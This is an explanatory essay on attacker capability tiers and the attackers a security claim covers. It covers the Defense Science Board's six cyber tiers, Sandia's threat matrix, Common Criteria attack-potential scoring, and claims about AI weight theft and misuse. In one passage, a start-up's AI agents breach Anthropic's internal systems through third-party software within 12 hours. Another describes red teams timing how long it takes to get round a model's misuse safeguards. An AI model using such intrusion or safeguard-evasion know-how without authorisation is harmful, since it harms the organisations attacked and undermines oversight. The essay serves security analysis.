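# Attacker capability tiers: naming which adversaries a security claim covers

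## What a security claim must say about its attackers

An attacker capability tier is a step on an ordered scale that groups attackers by what they can do. People who build, buy or regulate a system use such scales to name the attackers they expect it to withstand and the ones they do not. The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, sorted cyber threats into six tiers, and RAND, an American research institute, drew up five levels for operations to steal AI models. People also describe attackers by who they are ("terrorists", "criminals", "state actors"). A security claim states that a system will withstand certain attacks by certain attackers, and either kind of description can specify which attackers it covers.

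The claim "The weights are secure" is incomplete because it doesn't name an attacker. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. Suppose an evaluator hires one person with a laptop, who spends a weekend trying to get the weights and fails. The evaluator has learned something, but not whether the claim is true. Now suppose a foreign intelligence service befriends an engineer, waits three years and leaves with the file. The company can reply that it never promised to stop such an attacker, and nobody can use the claim to show otherwise.

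Any real system is secure against only some attackers. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026), a paper on the theory of secure programs, gives the two extremes: any system can defend against an adversary that observes and corrupts nothing, and none can defend against an omnipotent one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar criticism of its own field, defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. It argues that without a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, such defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

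Their rule also applies to researchers who attack defences. If a defender claims to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size on one measure, a researcher who succeeds with another kind of change has learned something useful but has not broken the defence, because the defender never claimed to withstand that kind. A person or group who might deliberately attack a system is a threat actor (or adversary), and one whom a claim expressly does not cover is an excluded adversary. The exclusion must be explicit, as in "we do not claim to stop X", so that customers are warned about X instead of having to discover it themselves.

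A security claim can state limits on its attacker and still be too weak to be useful. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They consider resisting such an attacker a bare minimum that does not indicate whether the defence will resist later attacks.

### Why a failure rate is not enough

Safety engineers have an established form for their claims, the safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Security engineers have borrowed the form. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of that work, gives the example claim "that a certain system is secure", supported by argument and evidence. Attackers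 can instead appear in an assumption. The sample assumption in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) is that threat agents cannot physically reach the system, which excludes attackers with physical access, such as a burglar, a cleaner or a night guard.

A case about accidents can often leave out attackers. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, separates normal threats (parts wear out), abnormal ones (hurricanes, earthquakes) and malevolent ones, and treats only the malevolent ones as a security matter. Engineers can estimate the mean time between failures for a pump by running many pumps for many hours and counting the breakdowns. The estimate carries over to next year's pumps because a pump's failures don't depend on whether an inspector is present.

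An attacker searches for inputs that make a system fail, so the rarity of those inputs is little protection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, and that failure rate may be good enough if the system will only ever receive random inputs. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of average behaviour, but sampling does not give the worst case.

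Attackers also change route when one fails. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, by Anthropic's account, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). A failure rate for Anthropic's defences computed from those days would have been zero.

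Cathedral did not reach the model weights. This may show that they are secure against one start-up with a few days to attack, but only if Cathedral was trying to reach them. The episode is no evidence about whether they are secure against a patient intelligence service, or against an engineer with a grudge and a valid login.

Mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty, because a proof of security covers only a model of the system. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that an attacker may violate one of the model's assumptions while every proved property still holds. So although a safety engineer can offer a rate, a security engineer has to start by limiting the claim to attackers with a stated amount of skill, time and access, such as those working from outside the building, and promise nothing beyond that.

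### What a description of an attacker can contain

A bound on attackers has to be stated in terms of specific characteristics, and most of these come from schemes that describe attackers without naming them. *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005), also from Sandia, rated attackers on seven characteristics, which the 2007 report then reworked. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, uses six and is meant for people who test AI models before release. STIX, a standard language in which organisations exchange information about cyber threats, supplies the labels that these schemes avoid. Together, these sources give eight things that one might specify about an attacker.

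| Attribute | One way to grade it | Whose grades |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Novice, intermediate or expert, with separate grades for computers and for physical systems | Duggan and colleagues |
| People | Ones, tens, tens of tens, hundreds | Duggan and colleagues |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | Zhang |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; more | Zhang |
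| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources under someone else's control; purpose-built resources of one's own; large, lasting facilities | Zhang |
| Existing access | Cannot place a member inside; can place one with limited access; can place one with unlimited access | Duggan and colleagues |
| Motive | Will accept no penalty; will risk prison; will accept deaths | Duggan and colleagues |
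| Legal or political status | Twelve types, among them criminal, hacker and terrorist | STIX, in Zhang's summary |

Two of these rows are hard to grade. The access row grades a group's ability to plant somebody, but an insider already has legitimate access to the organisation or its systems, and may have no team, no money and only ordinary skill. Money is hard to grade because it can buy other things, such as skill. Duggan rated funding in 2005 while calling it a multiplier, and the 2007 report removed it from the list of attributes, partly because the value of a currency changes over time. Both add that a group becomes easier to detect when it buys skill from outside.

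The term "state actor" fills only the last row of the table, so readers have to guess the other seven. Many will picture an agency with hundreds of specialists and years to work, but the term also covers a three-person police unit with an off-the-shelf hacking tool, and it excludes a criminal gang with far more skilled people.

This is an identity label, a description by who the attacker is, and the Sandia researchers dropped such labels on purpose. Duggan found names like "nation-state" and "hacker" "overloaded", and left example groups out of the 2005 table so that its users would have to compare an adversary with the entries rather than with a general impression. The 2007 report contains a second reason. Much of what the US government knew about the most capable groups was secret, but an analyst could give a power company a level number without naming anybody. The need for secrecy is a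 good reason for anonymous tiers, but it does not necessarily apply to a company's public promise.

Zhang's objection is more practical. A tester who learns only that the worry is "terrorists" has no basis for deciding whether the person playing the terrorist should get an afternoon or six months, or whether they may retrain the model or only type questions into it. Even a partial description of the attacker's skill and time would settle some of that.

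Labels also depend on someone identifying the attacker. In 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with internet traffic. Estonia had not been able to attribute the attacks to another state when the Sandia report came out. Duggan and colleagues still inferred that the attacker belonged in their top three levels, based on the length of the campaign, the range of targets and the degree of coordination. They admitted that they had assumed a single organisation, and that several separate groups with the same aim would need a fresh analysis.

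Regulators still use labels for attackers. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code requires AI companies to write a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their measures should stop, including non-state external threats and insiders. These labels describe an attacker's status ("non-state") or access ("external" and "insider"), but not the attacker's skill, money or time.

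### What a ranking adds and what it assumes

A full profile is precise but unwieldy. Zhang has five grades for five of the attributes and four for the other, which allows 12,500 different attackers, and no one will test against them all. An ordered scale ranks a few selected profiles, so buyers can compare two systems by the strongest tier each one withstands. A developer can also claim security "up to tier 3", which covers every attacker at or below that tier and expressly excludes those above it, without having to list them.

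The ceiling works only if attackers can be ranked in a single order. One attacker ranks above another if they are at least equal on every attribute and better on one or more. If one has more money and the other more skill, neither ranks higher until somebody decides how much skill a dollar is worth, which depends on the target. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order. On Zhang's grades, the longest ranking in which each attacker at least matches the one below on every attribute includes 24 of the 12,500 possible attackers.

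In Sandia's tables, a higher-ranked attacker is not more capable in every respect. In the 2005 version, Category III ranks above Category IV and has more money, determination and physical access, but Category IV has more stealth and better computer skills. In the 2007 version, where Level 1 is the most dangerous of eight, Level 2 attackers have medium knowledge of computers while those at Levels 3 and 4 have high knowledge. A company worried about someone copying a file over a network would therefore be unwise to assume that a defence that stopped Level 2 will stop Level 4. Level 7 has more people and time than Level 6 but less knowledge, which contradicts the report's remark that more technical staff necessarily means more knowledge.

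Duggan and colleagues concede that some attackers will fit no level exactly, and advise using the nearest. That seems fine for a conversation between an intelligence agency and a power company. It is riskier for a security claim that covers attackers up to a stated level, because an attacker rounded down to that level is then covered by a claim that nobody tested against their particular strengths. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or infrastructure, but a lot of relevant knowledge and plenty of time. Such a cell is hard to place at any single level.

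A security claim's ceiling on attacker capability can also become outdated as attackers gain new capabilities. A checklist for developers in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes whether they have accounted for such changes, including the possibility that a sophisticated actor has AI tools nobody else knows about.

### Two claims about AI models

AI developers often make two security claims: that outsiders cannot steal a model's weights, and that users cannot get serious harmful help from the model. The second claim concerns misuse, which means using a model to cause deliberate harm, either through its normal access or from a copy. Misuse may require only an account, while a thief has to find a way to reach the weights.

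*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the misuse claim for an imaginary developer and defines the attacker partly in numbers. A "novice" is an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The developer pays a red team to try to get round the safeguards and records how long they take to get harmful requests answered. It then combines those times with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, to calculate the expected harm with and without the model.

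That resembles the pump's failure rate, but for deliberate attackers. The developer can compute it only after specifying who those attackers are. The calculation excludes experts, and also two friends with $40,000 between them. The argument covers everyone it excludes with a separate premise, that the assistant can pose the risk in question only by helping novices along that route. If that premise is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when the number is right.

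An attacker's rank also matters differently in claims about theft and claims about misuse. More skill makes a thief more dangerous. With misuse, Zhang observes, someone with deep expertise needs only marginal help, while a beginner may depend on the model for steps an expert finds routine. Uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with their other means, therefore need not rise with rank, so a developer cannot simply copy a ceiling from one claim to the other.

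A developer's claim about misuse depends on its claim about theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an attacker who has the weights may be able to circumvent many of the safeguards against misuse. If the claim about theft excludes some class of thief, then the claim about misuse doesn't cover those thieves or anyone to whom they give a copy of the weights.

Any security claim that could be true excludes some attackers, and its writer has to describe them, either by a label for their status or by their capabilities and resources. Labels are short, and courts and governments already use them. An attacker's status may also bring advantages that a budget doesn't reflect, such as freedom from prosecution. Capabilities and resources are closer to what a defender has to stop, but someone must estimate them, and it may not be possible to rank attackers on a single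 scale. Which better describes the attackers a claim excludes?

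## The Defense Science Board's six cyber threat tiers

In May 2011 William Lynn, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the Defense Science Board for ways to measure and improve how well military systems would hold up under cyber attack. American forces owed much of their advantage to networks and software, and an adversary could erode that advantage by attacking those systems. A task force of 24 people worked on the question for 18 months and found no metric in government, business or universities that could determine or predict how secure a given system was. Its report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), instead sorts attackers into six tiers, which the task force used to decide which attackers the Pentagon should try to keep out.

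### Using, finding and creating vulnerabilities

The scale sorts attackers mainly by how they obtain vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let them into a system. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly exploit vulnerabilities that are already public, those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can create them in systems that were otherwise well protected.

The task force assigned each tier a nominal investment. Ready-made attack kits, which sold for between $40 and $4,000 at the time, let almost anyone exploit a known weakness that the owner had not fixed. Attackers in Tiers III and IV are better funded, and those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and take years.

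| Tier | What the attackers can do | Who they are or what they want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Run code and follow plans that other people made | "Script kiddies", often out to brag | Phishing: malicious code in an email from a stranger |
| II | Build their own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities | Often after something specific, such as financial data | Spear-phishing: malicious code in an email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
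| III | Discover and use unknown malicious code, and hide it deep in an operating system | Thieves who sell personal and corporate data to other criminals | None |
| IV | Work in well-funded professional teams to find new vulnerabilities and exploit them | Criminals or states | The Flame virus |
| V | Corrupt commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | States | Modified hardware |
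| VI | Combine cyber attacks with all their military and intelligence capabilities, at scale | States | Project GUNMAN |

In Sandia's levels, one attacker could rank above another despite having worse computer skills. The three classes here avoid that because they are cumulative. An agency that can tamper with a chip on its way to a customer, for example, can also buy a $40 kit. A security claim that covers attackers up to the top of a class is therefore fairly clear about which methods it includes. The line between the bottom and middle classes is less clear. One passage of the report puts people who write their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities in the middle class, but its table puts them in Tier II, which is in the bottom class.

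The task force's examples of Tier IV include Flame, which came to light in 2012 and whose complexity suggested a well-funded professional team. They also include the software behind a 2008 breach, in which an infected flash drive compromised classified military networks. (The report calls the case Operation Buckshot Yankee, the Pentagon's name for its response.) The task force based both judgements on what it took to write the software, which may differ from what it took to use it. The flash drive also fits the tier poorly, because the report describes Tiers III and IV as working through internet access, and somebody has to plug in a flash drive.

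### Project GUNMAN

The clearest example of creating a vulnerability is the Soviet bugging of IBM Selectric typewriters. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen typewriters containing Soviet listening devices reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains how the devices worked.

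A Selectric prints with a ball covered in raised characters, which turns and tilts to bring the right one over the ribbon. Metal arms control the ball, moving in a different combination for each character. Soviet technicians replaced six of the arms with versions that had strong magnets in their tips, and replaced a metal bar running the length of the machine with one that looked the same but contained electronics. Sensors in the bar picked up the magnets' movement and turned each keystroke into a four-bit code. The bar stored eight codes, then sent them in a very short radio burst to a nearby listening post. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, fewer than the keyboard has characters, so the listeners probably had to work out some of the text from probabilities.

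American inspectors missed the devices for about eight years. In 1978 a technician X-rayed some typewriters, but only the switch, motor and capacitor, assuming that any tampering would involve the power supply. Early versions of the device ran on batteries and did not alter those parts. The Soviets also transmitted in the same frequency band as their television stations, and could turn the devices off remotely when an inspection team was nearby.

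The US began a thorough search in 1983, after an ally found a different Soviet device in its own embassy. The NSA replaced the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and shipped about 11 tons of the old equipment home for inspection. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and found the circuits in the bar.

The weakness was only in the altered Selectrics, not in IBM's design, so an engineer could have studied one bought from a shop for years without finding it. Attackers in Tiers V and VI can add flaws to a product in this way, while those in the lower tiers rely on flaws that already exist. Finding and fixing flaws in a product's design doesn't protect a defender if the attacker adds a flaw to the particular copy the defender receives.

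NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a device in half an hour. Getting access to the typewriters was harder, and Soviet intelligence most likely did the work while Soviet customs held them. It also needed a listening post and circuits more advanced than any the NSA's engineers had seen. The Defense Science Board thought a modern equivalent was very feasible. An attacker could put a different chip inside a processor's ordinary packaging, and the chip could pass every test until a trigger, such as a particular set of coordinates, activated it.

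### Where the scale describes people instead of capabilities

The tiers combine an adversary's intent with its capabilities, although the task force's model of risk separates the two. Tier III attackers are defined as stealing data to sell to other criminals, so someone with the same skills who steals the same data to embarrass a company does not meet the definition. Tier IV covers "criminal or state" attackers, which includes most of the likely candidates but not a commercial spying firm that stays within its own country's laws. Only states qualify for Tiers V and VI.

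The report gives a counterexample to this last restriction when it mentions that criminals routinely fit altered card readers to cash machines to steal customers' details. Elsewhere, it gives modified hardware as an example of a Tier V or VI threat. These criminals are far less capable than Soviet intelligence, and tampering with a cash machine on the street is much easier than tampering with a factory, but they use a kind of method that the scale reserves for states. If a bank claims its cash machines are secure up to Tier IV, a customer can't tell whether the claim covers these criminals because they are not a state or excludes them because they alter hardware.

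The report's summary says that Tier V and VI capabilities are "today limited to just a few countries" and names the United States, China and Russia. That is a factual claim that could become false. The table, however, makes being a state part of Tier V's definition, so a private group that learned to corrupt chips in a factory would not fit any tier.

The only insiders the scale covers are those who work for an outside group, as with Sandia's grades for access. They appear at Tier VI, where spies use bribery and blackmail. No tier describes an insider who acts alone, such as a resentful engineer.

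People who use the scale have added other meanings. According to The CyberWire's *The global threat landscape*, Dennis McCallam of the defence company Northrop Grumman introduced a panel discussion with the six tiers, which ran from nuisances at Tier I to existential threats at Tier VI. That ranks attackers by the harm they do, which doesn't fit GUNMAN, a Tier VI operation that read the embassy's typing.

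### What "secure up to Tier IV" would mean

The Defense Science Board attached three cautions to its higher tiers. Each affects what a contractor could mean by telling the Pentagon that a network is "secure up to Tier IV". The Board did not phrase claims this way itself.

Highly capable attackers use the lowest-level methods that will work, so that they can hide among ordinary attacks and keep their best techniques secret. A Tier VI intelligence service may well get into the contractor's network with a phishing email, which is a Tier I method. That breach would disprove a claim about which methods the network withstands, but not a claim about which attackers it withstands, because the service is above the claimed ceiling. The contractor has an obvious interest in a claim about attackers, and the customer should insist on one about methods. A better claim would say that the network withstands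 attacks through known or newly discovered vulnerabilities, whoever carries them out. If true, this would help even against Tier VI, because the attacker would have to risk exposing a more valuable technique.

The same habit makes a record of past attacks poor evidence of who is interested in a network. If a network has seen only phishing for five years, that might mean that only amateurs have tried, or that phishing was enough for an intelligence service. The Pentagon's red teams, the testers who play the enemy in exercises, always got into its networks using Tier I and II methods, so a capable enemy would often have needed nothing better.

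The Board also warned that states may use non-state groups as proxies and give them access to higher-tier capabilities. If the contractor had tested the network against everything a particular criminal gang could do, and a foreign government then supplied the gang with doctored network equipment, the test would no longer be good evidence that the network could withstand the gang. A state's tools can also leak without its consent. This suggests that a tier describes an operation better than an organisation, and RAND's five operational capacity levels classify operations. The task force conceded that proxies blur its distinctions, especially in countries that do not keep the state separate from business and society.

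Scale is one of the main differences between Tiers V and VI. The task force allowed that an attacker with Tier VI methods and enough time could arguably get into almost any target. But such operations are slow and expensive, and a Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many of them at once.

For someone defending a single network, an attacker's scale matters because it affects the chance of being chosen as a target. Once an operation succeeds, it makes no difference to the victim how many others the attacker is running. A state that can manage only three such operations will pick its three best targets, while one that can manage hundreds may also target a company that makes bolts. When the contractor excludes Tiers V and VI, the customer therefore has to consider how attractive the network is to those attackers, which can't be learned by testing its defences.

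### Which attackers to defend against and which to deter

The task force used the tiers to divide up the Pentagon's strategy. It judged that the Pentagon could stop attackers in Tiers I and II if it ran its defences properly. Against Tiers III and IV, the Pentagon would have to defend known vulnerabilities and also limit the damage from attacks that succeeded. The task force considered full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible, so the United States would have to deter those attackers by persuading them that they would lose more from an attack than they would gain.

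The task force judged that protecting every military system from the most advanced attacks was "neither feasible nor affordable". It proposed protecting a small part of the armed forces to that standard, so that the US could always strike back. This part would include the nuclear forces and some conventional ones, such as submarines with long-range cruise missiles. For example, the Pentagon might set aside 20 aircraft, listed by tail number, out of a fleet of hundreds. Only those 20 would have to withstand Tier VI attacks, so the highest tier that defences had to cover would vary by system. The task force estimated that this protected force would cost more than $500 million a year, while better defences against the low and middle tiers would cost less than $50 million.

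A well-defended network keeps out anyone who lacks the means to get in, whoever they are, but a threat of retaliation works only on an attacker whom the US can identify and who has something to lose. The Defense Science Board believed deterrence would stay viable only because the attackers at Tiers V and VI were a few states with a lot at risk, and because it was confident that the US could trace an attack large enough to threaten the country's existence. It did not expect to deter terrorist organisations or lone individuals, so it put them among the low- and middle-tier threats that the Pentagon had to defend against.

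This is probably the best reason for defining the top tiers as states, but it leaves a gap. A terrorist group with Tier V capabilities would be too capable for the general defences to stop and might not care about retaliation. The strategy doesn't cover such a group, and defining Tier V as states makes the omission easy to miss. The gap is larger for a company that borrows the scale, because a company can't threaten military retaliation. If it excludes Tiers V and VI from its promises, it has to hope that its government deters those attackers or that they prefer other targets.

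Progress on the defensive half was slow. The Defense Science Board's *Cyber Defense Management* (2016) concluded that most Pentagon systems still lacked adequate protection. It found ample evidence that routine good practice, such as installing security updates promptly, stops the vast majority of attacks, but specified that this was a majority by number. Low-tier attackers are by far the most numerous, so a defender could stop 99% of attacks and still be breached by the first Tier IV team that tried.

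The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) keeps the division between defending and deterring, but names adversaries instead of numbering tiers. It says that for at least a decade the US would be unable to stop Russia or China from doing catastrophic damage to its critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, and would have to rely heavily on deterring them. It says the US could and should deny North Korea and Iran the ability to do such damage, and must prevent any significant attack by terrorists, who might not be deterred even if punishment were certain. The report again calls for a small protected force, now a "Thin Line" of strike systems that must be able to survive an attack by Russia or China, because protecting everything to that standard was not feasible.

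Naming adversaries made sense for deterrence, which works on the calculations of particular leaders, so planners have to know who those leaders are and what they value. But a US promise to withstand Tier IV stops covering North Korea if North Korea acquires Tier V capabilities, whereas a promise to withstand North Korea requires the US to improve its defences whenever North Korea improves its attacks. The Defense Science Board expected such improvement in 2017, and warned that lesser powers could develop tools, buy them or receive them from others. People who depend on the power grid would presumably prefer the promise that names North Korea, but it is harder to test because the testers have to find out what North Korea can do this year.

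## Scoring attacks by time, expertise and equipment

The Defense Science Board's tiers depend partly on who the attackers are. Two other schemes define each level by separate attributes, such as time and skill, without identifying particular attackers. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, scores attacks, while Sandia's generic threat matrix describes groups of attackers.

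### Attack potential

Under Common Criteria, a developer states what a product protects, an independent laboratory tries to break it, and a certification body issues a certificate for that version of the product. The laboratories' manual is the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). It measures an attack's difficulty by its attack potential, a score for the effort the attack needs. (The values below come from that edition. A revised version, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026.)

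An evaluator at the laboratory scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points for each value |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
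| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The time score covers the period from the first search for a weakness to the end of the attack. The points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information. The developer may share "restricted" information with outside partners under a confidentiality agreement, but keeps "sensitive" information within particular teams and limits "critical" information to a few individuals.

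The window of opportunity is how much access to the product the attack needs. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If the attacker can't get enough access, the attack is impossible and gets no score. In the manual's example, an attack needs two weeks at a site where patrols would discover the intruder sooner.

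The total puts the attack in one of five bands. If the attack succeeds, its band limits which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the developer can claim.

| Total | Band | Highest level the developer can claim if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
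| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A product at AVA_VAN.4, for example, has to withstand every attack that scores 19 or less.

### An attack that changes band

Suppose a company sells an encrypted USB drive certified at AVA_VAN.4. The drive's power consumption varies with its secret key, so an attacker can work out the key by measuring it. This takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4) and requires a design document that only one team at the company may read (7). The expert practises on two shop-bought drives, then needs the victim's drive for an afternoon (1) and power-analysis equipment, which the manual counts as specialised (4). The total of 22 falls in the High band, above the level that AVA_VAN.4 requires the drive to resist, so the drive can keep its certificate even though the attack works.

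If somebody posts the design document online, the 7 points for knowledge become 0 and the total falls to 15, which is Moderate. The developer can then claim only AVA_VAN.3, although neither the drive nor the attackers' skill has changed. Sharing the document with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement also lowers the rating to Moderate, because the document then counts as restricted (3 points) and the total becomes 18.

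The drive's original rating therefore depended on secrecy. Cryptographers traditionally try to avoid this by designing systems that stay secure when an attacker knows everything except the key. The Common Criteria approach is probably more realistic about commercial products, because a secret document slows attackers down. But it makes the security claim depend on everyone who has read the document keeping it secret.

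### How a laboratory tests the claim

The evaluator first looks for possible weaknesses. For AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, under the manual, evaluators should know about weaknesses reported on a relevant security mailing list or in a published bulletin. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they also search conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they must plan their examination of the design documents in advance instead of following up whatever looks suspicious. Each level therefore specifies how thoroughly the evaluator searches as well as which attacks the product should withstand. For example, AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to Basic attacks but differ in the thoroughness of the search.

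The evaluator then lists possible attacks, scores each one on paper and tries some of them out. The product fails if even one attack within the claimed band succeeds, such as a 21-point attack when the developer claims AVA_VAN.5. A weakness that takes more effort to exploit than the claimed band covers is called a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass with one.

A successful 12-point attack contradicts an AVA_VAN.3 claim no matter who carries it out, whereas a contractor who claimed to be "secure up to Tier IV" could blame a breach on a Tier VI attacker.

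The boundary is precise, but evaluators need not test whether anyone could exploit weaknesses that require more than the assumed attack potential, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). A customer who buys a product at AVA_VAN.3 therefore can't tell how hard a 14-point attack would be to find or how many exist.

The claim does not cover attacks on the cryptographic algorithm itself, whatever they score, although evaluators do check that the product implements its cryptography correctly. If a mathematician breaks the cipher in the USB drive, the AVA_VAN claim is still true even though the drive no longer protects its data.

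The names of the levels can also mislead. The EU's certification scheme, which uses Common Criteria, issues "substantial" and "high" certificates. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's cybersecurity agency explain that "substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, while "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. A product with a "high" certificate may therefore be certified to resist only attacks that score up to 13, two bands below the one that the manual calls High.

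### What adding points assumes

The points table puts an attacker's resources on a common scale. An expert scores 6 points more than a layman, and three months score 6 points more than one month, so an attack that takes an expert one month and an attack that takes a layman three months both total 10 points. Adding points in this way assumes that more time can make up for less skill.

Time can sometimes make up for a lack of expertise, because a layman can study, or leave a computer guessing passwords. But a layman who never learns power analysis could keep the USB drive for three years without getting the key. This matters little when scoring that attack, since the evaluator will see that it needs an expert, but it matters when the total describes a person, as in the manual's phrase "an attacker possessing" a given attack potential. A patient amateur and a hurried specialist may both be capable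 of 10-point attacks, but each might be unable to carry out the other's.

The extent to which one factor can substitute for another also varies between attacks. Suppose a layman can copy the encrypted data from a drive in an afternoon, but a laptop would then need seven months to guess the password. The attack scores 19 for time and 1 for access, and the total of 20 is rated High. With 500 laptops, the guessing takes about ten hours. The manual counts hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, so the attack now scores 4 for equipment, 1 for access and 0 for time, and the total of 5 is rated Basic. The manual warns that factors can substitute for each other and tells evaluators to consider the lower-scoring combination when they assess how someone would carry out an attack. The correct score is therefore 5, but an evaluator will find it only if they think of using 500 laptops.

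Extra people add no points if they have the same level of skill. Under the manual, several proficient people still count as "proficient". An attack that would take one of them ten months scores 22, but it scores 7 if ten of them can share the work and finish in a month. The number of people is one of the main differences between a hobbyist and an intelligence agency, but the table reflects it only through the time a larger team saves.

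The Common Criteria Maintenance Board admits that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also lets evaluators choose values between those in the table. The Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide, so a small difference in judgement can decide whether a product passes. Malacario and colleagues, citing earlier research, call the method too generic, abstract and subjective.

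The manual's worked example supports this criticism. Users log in with a code of at least four digits, all different and not in sequence, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. An attacker can try one a minute, so finding the right one takes about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, but it also describes the attacker's access as easy, which should add another point according to its table. It then calls the result too low to count as Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0. The product would fail even without these errors, but similar errors could change the outcome for a score near the boundary between two bands.

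Some industries have their own versions of the method. Smart-card specialists have written adjusted tables, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) interprets the manual for equipment such as tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been driving. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

A proposed ISO/IEC standard would do the same for image recognition by deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. According to the proposal, evaluators cannot apply the generic table to such systems without modification or extra guidance. It suggests measures such as computing time, the number of queries an attacker must send to the model, and whether the attacker can see the model's inner workings. For example, an attacker might fool a shop's automatic till with a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. Evaluators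 would concentrate on stickers that work on real objects and spend less time on changes that work only in a digital image.

According to the proposal, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title between 2022 and 2024, far more than a laboratory can read for one product. With a suitable scoring table, the laboratory could ignore attacks that are too difficult for the claimed level. The standard was still a working draft in March 2026, according to the *Liaison Statement* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the committee writing it.

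### Sandia's generic threat matrix

Duggan and colleagues describe the group behind an attack, whereas Common Criteria scores the attack itself. Three of their attributes measure the group's commitment: intensity (what it will risk), stealth (how well it keeps its plans and structure secret) and time (how long it can spend preparing). The others measure its resources: technical personnel, knowledge and access. In their matrix, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low.

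| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | H | H | H | M | H | M | M | L |
| Stealth | H | H | H | H | M | M | M | L |
| Time | Years to decades | Years to decades | Months to years | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Months to years | Days to weeks |
| Technical personnel | Hundreds | Tens of tens | Tens of tens | Tens | Tens | Ones | Tens | Ones |
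| Computer knowledge | H | M | H | H | M | M | L | L |
| Physical knowledge | H | H | M | M | M | M | L | L |
| Access | H | M | M | M | M | L | L | L |

The personnel grades reflect how a group is organised as well as its size. "Tens of tens" means several small teams with limited contact between them, while "hundreds" means everyone can communicate. The grades count only people who can build or use the group's weapons, so an organisation with a thousand members might have a grade of "tens".

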